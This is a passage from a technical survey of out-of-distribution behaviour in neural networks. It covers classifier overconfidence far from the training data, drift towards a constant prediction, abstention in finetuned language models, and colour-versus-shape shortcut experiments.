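fits both training points, and it gives the red square the value 1 − 2a. That is 1 for a pure shape rule and −1 for a pure colour rule. Theorem 2 offers no guarantee here, and Theorem 1 does not help either, because it concerns the slope far out along a ray, not which value of a the network settles on. In this coding the red square is no farther from the origin than a green one.

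### Graph networks with the bend built in

Some networks do extrapolate on non-linear tasks. Graph networks, which process objects (nodes) and the links between them, can find shortest paths in road maps much larger than any in training. A graph network stores a few numbers for each node and updates them by applying a small neural network to each neighbour and combining the results.

The classical Bellman–Ford algorithm works in the same way. At step k it computes the distance to node u as

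d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u)]

where w is the length of the link. If one neighbour is 3 away with a link of 4, and another is 5 away with a link of 1, the answer is the smaller of 7 and 6. When the graph network combines its results by taking a minimum, the small network only has to learn to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so it can carry over to roads a hundred times as long. When the graph network adds up its results instead, as is more common, the small network has to imitate the minimum, and that imitation fails outside the training range.

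Xu and colleagues confirmed this on two graph tasks, finding shortest paths and finding the largest number of links at any node. For the second task, they proved that a simple graph network with a built-in maximum learns the right function if the training graphs are varied enough. A training set made up only of rings, where every node has two links, does not meet this condition. In the shortest-path experiments, errors were largest when the training graphs had either very few or very many links.

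The non-linear step can also be built into the input, as in the periodic and power-law examples. For planets or stars moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network the ratio of mass to squared distance, with its direction, for each pair of bodies. The network then only had to add and scale these terms, and it extrapolated better to unfamiliar masses and distances. The built-in steps made less difference inside the training range, because a network can approximate a minimum or an inverse square there.

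### Confidence far from the data

For a classifier, straight-line continuation applies to the logits. Suppose that the gap between the two logits grows as 0.5t along some ray. The probability of the leading class is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5t))

which is 73% at t = 2, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20. The classifier becomes more certain simply because the input is larger.

Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction. Their theorem assumes that no region has the same slopes for two classes, and such a region would be very unusual in a trained network. Unlike the results of Xu and colleagues, the theorem does not depend on the loss, the width or the training method. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to reduce confidence, only delays the effect. If the constant is 10, the classifier in the example reaches 99.3% confidence at t = 100.

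A radial basis function network, by contrast, builds each logit from bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples. These functions fall to zero far from all the training examples, so the logits become equal and each of K classes gets probability 1/K.

Pixel values are bounded, so a picture cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and corrupting real photographs more heavily often lowers a classifier's confidence. But scaling can still produce high confidence within the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues multiplied pictures of random noise by increasing factors until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. When they clipped the pictures to valid pixel values, at least 98.7% still received more than 95% confidence on each of four datasets.

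Their remedy is to add noise images to the training set and penalise confident answers on them. A stronger version first searches for the change to each noise image, of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, that makes the network most confident, and then penalises confidence on the changed image. The table gives the average probability that networks trained on CIFAR-10 assign to their top class, which would be 0.1 under complete uncertainty.

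| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise images | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The remedy did not reduce accuracy on the original task, but it did not help with the photographs most like the training data. It also did not eliminate the far-away problem, because the networks were still piecewise linear and the theorem still applied. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

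### Changing the architecture

In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) change the last layer instead. They add a class for unfamiliar inputs and compute its logit from the squares of the last hidden layer's outputs, with positive weights. Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to t, while the new one grows as t². If the leading logit is 0.5t and the new one is 0.01t², the new one is larger beyond t = 50. Rashid and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the new logit eventually becomes the largest in almost every direction, under the same mild condition on slopes.

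They tested the method on noise multiplied by 10,000, using a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The method accepted none of the noise as familiar. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier accepted all of it, as did outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on a large set of unrelated pictures.

The new method cut the share of realistic unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 51.1% to 6.0%. An extra class without the squares did just as well, at 5.7%, so the squares matter mainly for inputs far from the training data. Both extra-class methods needed 300,000 unrelated images for training.

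Layer normalisation, a standard component of many modern networks, can also stop the growth. It subtracts the mean from the numbers in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. If all the numbers become ten times larger, so do the mean and the standard deviation, so the result is unchanged. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output within a fixed limit for all inputs. Without it, some training sets make the output grow without bound.

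The guarantee depends on gradient descent as well as the architecture. Ziomek and colleagues show that some weight settings minimise the training loss but still give unbounded outputs, even with layer normalisation.

Layer normalisation limits a classifier's logits, which stops its confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 100%. The limit may be too high to help, since a logit gap of 10 already gives 99.995% confidence. Rashid and colleagues add that batch normalisation bounds the logits on the training set but not on inputs arbitrarily far from it.

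### Must a model be exact to extrapolate?

Rocha and colleagues propose a general explanation for these successes and failures. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data, and that an approximation fitted to one region is not enough.

The absolute-value function consists of two straight pieces, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly, and one trained on a range that includes the corner at zero extrapolates with almost no error. However, a network that can represent a function may still fail to extrapolate it. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data cover only three, it cannot learn where the others are.

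In another experiment, the target was 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. Rocha and colleagues gave one group of networks only r as input, so the networks' output could not depend on angle. This let them extrapolate to new angles, where their average error was 0.046, compared with 0.049 on familiar inputs. It did not help at new distances, where their average error was 4.88, compared with 2.42 for general-purpose networks.

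Rocha and colleagues also compared networks with a program that searches for formulas, using the target sin(x² + y²). Depending on its starting weights, a network with sine units reached a training loss about 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's. Outside the training region, the sine network's error was still between 1.10 and 1.31, although always answering zero could never be off by more than 1. The search program found the exact formula, which it could do because its permitted operations included the sine. When the researchers removed the sine, the program returned a wrong formula without warning. They acknowledge this dependence and argue that people have supplied the exact part of nearly every system that extrapolates.

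The strength of the thesis depends on what "generalises" means. Rocha and colleagues say high accuracy on new data would not refute their thesis. They would accept only a counterexample in which a fitted model exactly matches a process that is not piecewise linear, and does not get worse on shifts an opponent chooses. By that standard, the thesis is close to true by definition, because a fitted approximation nearly always leaves some error.

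The thesis is too strong if generalising means being accurate enough to be useful. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins from nine measurements, then tested them on proteins with a larger surface area than any in training. An ordinary network had an R² of 0.31 on the large proteins, and networks with layer normalisation had 0.50, compared with about 0.60 on proteins of familiar size. These networks had no built-in protein physics, and the improvement came from avoiding extreme predictions. The climate networks that used relative humidity were also approximations, and they stayed accurate in much warmer climates.

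Rocha and colleagues discuss mixed evidence from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which each task has its own rule for transforming coloured grids. Li and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same problems, one that wrote a program for each puzzle and one that predicted the answer grid directly. The programs did better on precise calculations and combinations of several concepts, while the direct predictions did better on vaguer visual concepts. Rocha and colleagues take this as support for their view, but the direct predictors also solved new puzzles without executing an exact rule.

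Exactness matters most when a prediction goes far beyond the data or passes through many steps. If each step doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001, the total error can reach about 105 after twenty steps. Exact steps add no error, however long the chain. Over a short range, a straight line that matches a parabola's height and slope at the point where they separate may be accurate enough.

A network could compute colour exactly and still classify every red square as a circle.

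## Drift towards a constant prediction

With photographs and text, a classifier often becomes less confident the farther an input lies from the training data, although the straight-line results suggest the opposite. Kang and colleagues found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to move towards one fixed value. This value is usually close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best prediction that ignores the input.

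### The best constant for each loss

The OCS is the constant c that minimises

(1/N) Σ L(c, y_i)

so it depends on the loss L and the training labels y_i, but not on the inputs. Take cross-entropy first, and suppose that 75% of the training pictures show squares. If the network always gives "square" the probability p, its average loss is −0.75 ln p − 0.25 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.75. In general, the OCS for cross-entropy gives each class its share of the training labels.

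For squared error, the OCS is the average label. A network trained with the Gaussian likelihood predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and its loss on a label y is

ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²

The best constant μ is again the average label, and the best constant σ is the standard deviation of the labels. If the training set has equal numbers of faces aged 20, 40 and 60, the OCS is a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 16. On familiar faces a good network predicts a much smaller σ, so its predictions become less certain as they drift towards the OCS.

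The OCS can also be a confident prediction. If 98% of the scans used to train a screening program are healthy, its prediction for an unfamiliar scan would drift towards a 98% probability of "healthy".

### Eight datasets and an OOD score

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on a shifted version of each. Some shifts were artificial, such as blurred faces or corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. The natural shifts were sketches in place of photographs, skin images from other countries, new subclasses of familiar animals and objects, and product reviews by other customers. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. The training objective was cross-entropy for classification, squared error for predicting rewards, and the Gaussian likelihood for predicting continuous quantities such as age.

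To measure the size of each shift, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the test set from the training set. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier assigns to test examples being from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The researchers then measured the distance between the network's predictions and the OCS. For rewards they used the squared difference, and for the other tasks they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

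The higher the OOD score, the closer the predictions were to the OCS. This trend held fairly consistently across the three losses, both kinds of architecture, and natural and artificial shifts. For a classifier with balanced classes, the trend might only mean that all the logits shrink, since equal logits give equal probabilities. The Gaussian networks are evidence against that explanation, because their predicted standard deviation rose as the shift grew.

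The OOD score measures how distinguishable the training and test sets are, which is not quite the same as how unfamiliar the test inputs are. If the training set is half green squares and half red circles, a test set of only green squares scores about 0.67, even though every picture in it is familiar.

### Confidence falls, but not all the way

Part of this pattern was already known for classifiers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the probability a classifier gives its top class to measure how familiar an input is. The paper scored this baseline by its AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher top probability than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

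| Trained on | Tested on | Average top probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| MNIST digits (10 classes) | Other handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST digits | Printed letters | 92% | 85% |
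| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |

The unfamiliar inputs usually got lower probabilities than the familiar ones, so ranking inputs by probability helps tell the two apart. But if the predictions had fully reverted to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the top probability would have been 10% with ten equally common classes and 1% with a hundred. The drift was therefore far from complete, and someone who took the 91% probability for noise at face value would trust a meaningless answer.

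Confidence does not always fall steadily as images become less like the training data. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary MNIST network gave its top class an average probability of 99% on digits, 82% on letters, 65% on clothing and 49% on greyscale photographs, which fits the drift well. But their CIFAR-10 network was more confident on noise than on any of four sets of unfamiliar photographs.

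Hendrycks and Gimpel also found lower probabilities on misclassified inputs from the familiar data. This weakens Kang and colleagues' result on product reviews. They kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, to enlarge the shift, so some of the apparent drift may come from that selection. The reviews were also their only text dataset and their only test of a transformer.

### How the signal fades

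Let φ(x) be the input to a layer with weight matrix W and biases b. Wφ(x) depends on x but b does not, so if Wφ(x) becomes small, the biases largely determine the output.

The product can shrink even when φ(x) is as long as usual, because a trained weight matrix often responds strongly to only a few directions. For example, a unit with weights (2, 0) outputs 10 for the vector (5, 0) but only 2 for (1, 4.9), which has almost the same length. If three successive layers each pass on only a fifth of the usual signal, less than 1% of it remains.

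Kang and colleagues measured these steps in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using rotated digits and noisy photographs as unfamiliar inputs. As the shift increased, a smaller share of φ(x) lay in the directions to which W responds most. In the later layers, Wφ(x) also became shorter than on familiar inputs, and the effect grew from layer to layer. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases contributed to the output, the result was close to the OCS for both cross-entropy and squared error. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends, as did networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

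Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explain that the signal fades because training makes a network's later units respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes. Unfamiliar pictures usually lack these patterns or combine them in unusual ways. To test this on a wide range of inputs, Pearce and colleagues shrank the MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black or white pixels and gave a trained network about 100 million random images of that size. The images it classified most confidently contained recognisable, if noisy, parts of digits.

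They summarise the effect in a formula for the top probability among K classes:

p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−r·(1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

Here r is the length of the last hidden layer's output, and θ is the angle between that output and the top class's weight vector. The formula assumes that the classes' weight vectors are equally long and evenly spread, and that the other classes have equal logits. With ten classes, r = 10 and cos θ = 1, the top class gets a probability of more than 99.9%. Reducing r to 4 lowers this to 90%, and also reducing cos θ to 0.5 lowers it to 56%. If r is zero, every class gets 10%.

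*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) also reports this shrinking. It used a CIFAR-10 classifier with only two units in the last hidden layer, so that the layer's outputs could be plotted directly, and pictures of house numbers gathered near the origin. But length is not a reliable sign of familiarity, because it also varies strongly within and between the training classes, as *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports.

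### What the theorem assumes and proves

Kang and colleagues also analyse the shrinking mathematically, for a deep ReLU network with two classes and no biases. Such a network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a constant multiplies its output by a fixed power of that constant. They assume that

- every input has length at most 1;
- a smaller network can already separate the training examples, with an output of at least 1 on the correct side;
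- training uses an exponential loss and infinitely small steps, and reaches the smallest weights that achieve this separation.

Under these conditions, each weight matrix in a sufficiently deep and wide network is nearly of rank one, which means that it responds to almost only one direction. The theorem concerns unfamiliar inputs whose representations at some layer have an average component of at most ε along that layer's direction. Up to a constant factor, their average output is then at most

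C₀·(ε + C₂^(−1/L)·√((L + 1)/L))

where L is the number of layers, C₀ limits how much the layers together can amplify a signal, and C₂ is another constant.

The theorem does not prove that unfamiliar inputs have a small component along this direction. Kang and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis, and their measurements support it. The bound is also weaker than the accompanying explanation suggests. Its second term tends to 1 as L grows, so even with ε = 0 it does not force the output below the value of 1 that training examples reach. The proof contains a tighter expression,

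√(C^(2/L)·(L + 1)/L − 1)

with a constant C, which does tend to zero. A stronger theorem therefore seems possible.

A network without biases outputs zero when the signal vanishes, whatever the class frequencies. A further result covers networks with a bias in the last layer and labels coded as +1 and −1. The learned bias is then proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. If the two classes occur in the same proportions among these examples as in the whole training set, the bias approximates the OCS.

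### Choosing a loss that leads to abstention

If predictions drift towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), a designer can choose a loss whose OCS is a safe action. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that can classify a picture or abstain. It receives +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

One version of the program predicts the reward for each action, using squared error, and takes the action with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

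0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The OCS is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a program abstains when its predictions reach the OCS. An ordinary classifier, however, is trained only on pictures whose correct output is a class. Its OCS gives abstaining a probability of zero, so it picks a class no matter how evenly its probabilities are spread.

The partial drift seen in practice could be enough to cause abstention. Suppose the reward model's prediction for the leading class starts at +1 and moves linearly towards −3.5. After a fraction λ of the distance, the prediction is 1 − 4.5λ, which falls below zero once λ exceeds about 0.22. Abstaining then has the highest predicted reward.

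In tests on four image datasets, the reward model abstained more often as the shift increased, while the ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the reward model increasingly outperformed the classifier as the shift grew. Its rewards came fairly close to those of an idealised program that used the shifted data to correct its probabilities before deciding when to abstain.

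The comparison omits a simple alternative, which is an ordinary classifier that answers only when its uncorrected confidence exceeds 80%. With these rewards, the expected reward for answering is p − 4(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right, and this is positive only above 80%. Such a classifier would sometimes abstain, but the MNIST network's average confidence of 91% on noise suggests that it would also answer many meaningless inputs. It is unclear how much of the reward model's advantage would remain against this alternative.

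### Two meanings of "far"

The drift seems to contradict a theorem by Hein and colleagues because, as Pearce and colleagues point out, the two findings use "far from the training data" in different senses. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number. In the drift experiments, the inputs have unfamiliar content, but their pixel values stay in the normal range. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem needs unbounded inputs and does not directly apply to images.

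A ReLU network without biases shows how both can be true. Multiplying its input by t multiplies its logits by t, so the gap between two logits is the input's length times a number that depends on its direction. Suppose a familiar picture of length 1 gives a gap of 8, for a confidence of 99.97%, and an unfamiliar one of the same length gives a gap of 0.4, for a confidence of 60%. If the unfamiliar picture becomes twenty times as bright, its gap also rises to 8 and its confidence to 99.97%. Drift describes the effect of an unfamiliar direction, while the confidence theorem describes the effect of length. Kang and colleagues' theorem excludes the effect of length by limiting inputs to length 1.

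This also explains why plots of networks with only two inputs can mislead. Such a network has few patterns to extract, and the easiest way to leave the training data is to make the inputs larger. Pearce and colleagues argue that these plots show the growth in confidence but leave out the filtering that occurs in deep networks with complex inputs.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha and colleagues accept both findings and attribute the difference to bounded softmax outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs. Bounded outputs do not fully explain the difference, because a softmax probability can still approach 100%. Normalisation cannot be essential, since Kang and colleagues observed the drift in networks without it. Limited pixel values do not guarantee low confidence, as Hein and colleagues showed with clipped noise images.

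Rocha and colleagues add that a constant prediction can be more dangerous than one that grows absurdly large, because users are less likely to suspect it. A user will notice the error if an age estimator returns 400, but may not notice if it returns 40 for a picture that contains no face.

### Inputs that move predictions the other way

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions moved away from the OCS. The first involved adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures with small changes chosen to increase the loss. An MNIST classifier's predictions were farther from the OCS on these images than on unaltered digits, and the signal was stronger in every layer measured. This is likely because the search for harmful changes finds ones that match the network's weights.

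In the second case, which involved no deliberate attack, a network that estimated age from faces drifted towards the OCS when the experimenters blurred the pictures, but not when they added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels to extreme values. As the noise increased, the network predicted higher ages and its internal signal grew. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise was unfamiliar to a person but contained a pattern that the network responded to strongly.

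Ambiguous training data can also weaken the link between confidence and familiarity. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) describes an experiment with such data in which softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the output spreads probability across the classes, took arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs. A network should give uncertain predictions for ambiguous training examples, so an uncertain prediction no longer indicates that an input is new.

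### Tables and language models

For tabular models such as TabPFN, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a similar result differently. These models use attention weights to combine information from the labelled rows. The proof assumes that, for a very unfamiliar row, the weights on all labelled rows are nearly equal. The model then averages over the whole table and makes the same prediction for every such row, so it is only as accurate as a constant guess. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which fails if an unfamiliar row matches a few labelled rows much better than the others. The constant prediction may also differ from the OCS.

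Language models learn first from a large body of general text and then, in finetuning, from a smaller set of example questions and responses. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested whether a finetuned model also has a default response. They used Llama 2 7B and classed a question as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before finetuning.

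They hypothesise that finetuning cannot easily teach the model the right answers to unfamiliar questions, but can teach it which kinds of response go with them. The model should then default to the best constant response to the unfamiliar finetuning examples, not to the whole training set. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were spread evenly for familiar questions but always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new unfamiliar questions, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

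An experiment with trivia questions isolates the cause more clearly. One model was finetuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave this answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model was finetuned with just as many "I don't know" examples, but these were assigned to questions at random. It gave the answer about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

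Rewards had a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, the model received +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options had an average reward of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when the reward for abstaining was also −3, and increasingly abstained when it was 0.

Reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, drifted as well. They rated unfamiliar responses as correct if all the unfamiliar examples in their training data were correct, and as false if all were false. Kang, Wallace and colleagues found overestimates more harmful than underestimates, and they made long biographies and plot summaries more factual by using reward models that avoid overestimating.

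These experiments extend the idea of a default response but do not repeat the original test, because the new questions came from the same source as the finetuning questions and only the knowledge they required was unfamiliar. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) offers a possible counterexample. It gave a language model two points of a bell curve between −5 and 5 and had it predict the curve's values at inputs from 10 to 10,000. The predictions did not appear to collapse to a generic default, but a bell curve is usually almost zero that far out, and zero is also a natural default, so the test cannot easily distinguish a correct prediction from a default one.

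### Why a red square need not trigger the drift

The drift depends on a weak internal signal, and a red square may produce a strong one, because red and squares both appeared in training, though never together. This is an inference, since none of the experiments above tested pictures in which two perfectly correlated features conflict.

There is indirect evidence for this drift. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that image classifiers detect new kinds of object mainly because familiar features are missing, not because new ones are present. Consistent with this, *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) found that unfamiliar photographs were harder to detect after resizing, which keeps an object's overall structure, than after cropping, which disrupts it. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap"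 for the related problem that networks confidently mistake new categories for similar ones from training.

The network may also lose some of the information that would reveal a new combination. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that small weights suppress features that do little to separate the training classes but could help identify unknown ones. Their detector improved when it also used the features from before this suppression.

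Pearce and colleagues estimated how much such losses matter. They trained networks on five image datasets and used each network's confidence to detect pictures from the other four. The average AUROC was 88.4%, which is 11.6 points short of perfect. They attributed 4.2 of these points mainly to unfamiliar pictures that landed in high-confidence regions away from the training examples. The other 7.4 points came from unfamiliar pictures whose internal representations overlapped with those of training examples. This split assumes they measured overlap accurately. Networks pretrained on a large image collection had almost no overlap on five other tasks, so the amount of overlap depends on what a network has learned to represent.

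For the red square, suppose that the logit gap in favour of "square" is

a·colour + b·shape

with green and square coded as +1 and red and circle as −1, as before. If a = 5 and b = 1, a green square has a gap of 6 and a 99.8% probability of being a square. A red square has a gap of −4, so the network gives "circle" a probability of 98.2%. A program that predicted rewards from the same features would probably answer "circle" too, instead of abstaining. If a and b were both 3, the red square would get 50% for each class, which equals the OCS for a balanced training set, but only because two strong signals cancelled out.

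## Toy classifiers in which colour competes with shape

Researchers have tested many small classifiers on conflict inputs such as the red square. Colour usually wins, though not in every design.

### The conflict-input test

The experimenter first trains a network on pictures in which colour and shape always indicate the same label, then tests it on pictures in which they indicate different labels and records which feature its answers match.

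Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, extended this to any number of features. They named their procedure after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to check whether a person can switch sorting rules. Each feature has L possible values, one for each of L labels. The training set contains only pictures whose feature values all correspond to the same label. In a table with colours as rows and shapes as columns, these pictures fill the diagonal.

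The test set covers the whole table evenly. The experimenter scores the same answers several times, once against each feature. With K features, the score for feature k is

acc_k = (1/L^K) Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values, X is a picture with that combination, and i_k is the label that feature k points to.

With three colours and three shapes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% on colour and 33.3% on shape, because colour and shape indicate the same class in three of the nine combinations. A shape score of 33.3% is therefore expected from a network that ignores shape.

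An answer to a conflict input can match colour or shape but not both, so the colour and shape scores add up to at most 1 + 1/L. With three classes, a network that scores 45% on shape can score at most 88% on colour.

### Colour against shape, size and orientation

Scimeca and colleagues used DSprites, a public collection of 64-by-64-pixel pictures that each show one simple shape on a black background. The collection contains every combination of shape, size, orientation and position. The researchers added four colours, making 2,949,120 pictures. In the main experiment, colour, shape, size and orientation had three values each, and each feature alone predicted the training label perfectly, so training covered 3 of the 81 combinations of these features. Position varied at random.

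They trained three kinds of network, ten times each from different random starting weights: a plain feed-forward network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet-20), and a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small patches and learns to combine information from them.

The feed-forward network, the vision transformer and ResNet-20 all scored near 100% on colour. The first two scored 33.3% on shape, size and orientation, as a rule based only on colour would. ResNet-20 also picked up some size, shape and orientation, in that order. Results varied little between runs, so the random starting weights did not determine which feature the networks relied on most.

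When colour varied at random and only the other three features predicted the label, the classifiers relied most on size. The order of the rest stayed the same, so shape, the feature a designer would most likely want them to use, ranked behind both colour and size.

In a larger follow-up, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 ResNet-18 networks on coloured DSprites. Every network scored higher on colour than on any other feature. This comparison only identifies the leading feature, so some of the networks may have used the others a little.

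The original study also tested photographs of faces from UTKFace, labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Each feature had two values, and all three agreed in training. No feature matched colour's near-perfect score, but all three kinds of network ranked ethnicity first, gender second and age third. When ethnicity was left out, gender came first. In the follow-up, all 100 networks trained on these faces classified by ethnicity. Another 100, trained on photographs of celebrities in which skin tone and face shape agreed, all classified by skin tone. A developer who trained an age classifier on only such data would probably get one that sorts people by ethnicity.

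Scimeca and colleagues noticed that none of the three labelled features (age, gender and ethnicity) fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on faces like those in training. They suggest that the networks also used an unlabelled feature, such as a detail of the photographs. This is possible, but a mixture of the three labelled features would have a similar effect. A network that took a majority vote of the three would be right on every face where they agree, but would score only 75% on each feature across all combinations of the three.

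### What happens to the losing feature

A network that classifies pictures by colour may still contain information about shape. To test for this, Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), froze a network and recorded the numbers in one of its layers for many pictures. They then trained a decoder, a single linear layer, to predict the shape, colour or texture from those numbers. If the decoder succeeds on new pictures, the recorded layer contains that information, whether or not the network's answers depend on it.

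The pictures combined ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, and the networks were AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard convolutional designs. Even in untrained networks, the decoders identified all three features better than chance. Colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. A decoder identified colour without error from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet.

Hermann and Lampinen first trained networks on pictures in which the three features were unrelated and only one determined the label. Training made that feature easier to decode and the other two harder, although decoding accuracy for those two stayed above chance.

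In the next experiment, two features agreed on every training picture. When colour and shape agreed, colour could be read almost perfectly from the trained network, but shape much less reliably. In two layers of AlexNet, shape was even harder to read than before training, although it had predicted every label correctly. When shape and texture agreed, shape was easier to read after training than texture, which had become harder to read. In both cases, the feature that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read in the untrained network.

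In the final experiment, one feature predicted the label perfectly while a second matched the label only some of the time. The second feature stayed at or below its untrained level until its agreement with the label reached 90%, when it rose slightly above that level.

These results concern what a network represents. Hermann and Lampinen did not test the networks trained on pictures with conflict inputs, but in an experiment without pictures they directly measured which feature a network uses. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The second half contained a hard feature, which depends on whether certain entries differ and takes several layers to extract. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the easy feature's match rate varied from 50% to 100%.

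The network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one even when the easy feature alone predicted the label correctly for only 80% of inputs and the hard feature alone for 90%. The training set had only 256 examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether more data would have changed this.

How much a classifier relies on a spurious feature still depends on how strongly that feature predicts the label. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning* varied how often a texture matched an object's class, then measured how often classifiers followed shape when the two conflicted. In a test with ten digit classes, they followed shape 55% of the time when the texture had matched at the chance rate of 10%, 38% when it had matched 75% of the time, and 0.5% when it had always matched. Most of the drop came between 75% and 100%. The pattern was similar with four classes and grey textures,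 where the rate fell from 81% to 3%, so colour was not the cause. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) adds that classifiers followed shape most often when the underlying network had kept shape information in an easily readable form.

### Giving each feature the same number of pixels

Colour's advantage may come partly from the way experimenters draw their pictures. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested this with ten small items: circles in four colours, three shapes (a square, a triangle and a plus sign) and three textured patches. Each class was a pair of items shown side by side in one picture, such as a blue circle and a plus sign. They divided the 45 possible pairs into nine datasets of five classes, so that every item appeared once in each dataset.

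The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and then tested it on all 45 pairs, most of which combined items from two different classes. An item's preference score was the share of its appearances in which the network chose that item's class. They averaged the scores over five training runs.

The score rose in proportion to the number of pixels in the item. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes, so that the largest items became the smallest, the ranking reversed. With size accounted for, the network had no clear preference for colour, shape or texture. An item's score also fell when its hue varied from picture to picture, when it was made more like an item from another class, or when it was left out of some of its class's training pictures.

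This is good evidence against a fixed preference for colour as such. It doesn't carry over directly to the red square, because Wolff and Wolff's coloured circle is a separate object next to the shape. In the squares-and-circles pictures, colour and shape belong to the same object. Every pixel of a green square is green, while only the outline distinguishes it from a circle, so enlarging one feature also enlarges the other.

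The test pictures can affect the result as much as the training pictures. A well-known conflict test from 2019 combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Wolff and Wolff gave these pictures to a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 21% followed shape. For the same network, that share rose to 66% when they blanked out the texture in the background, and to 88% when they also shrank the object to half its size.

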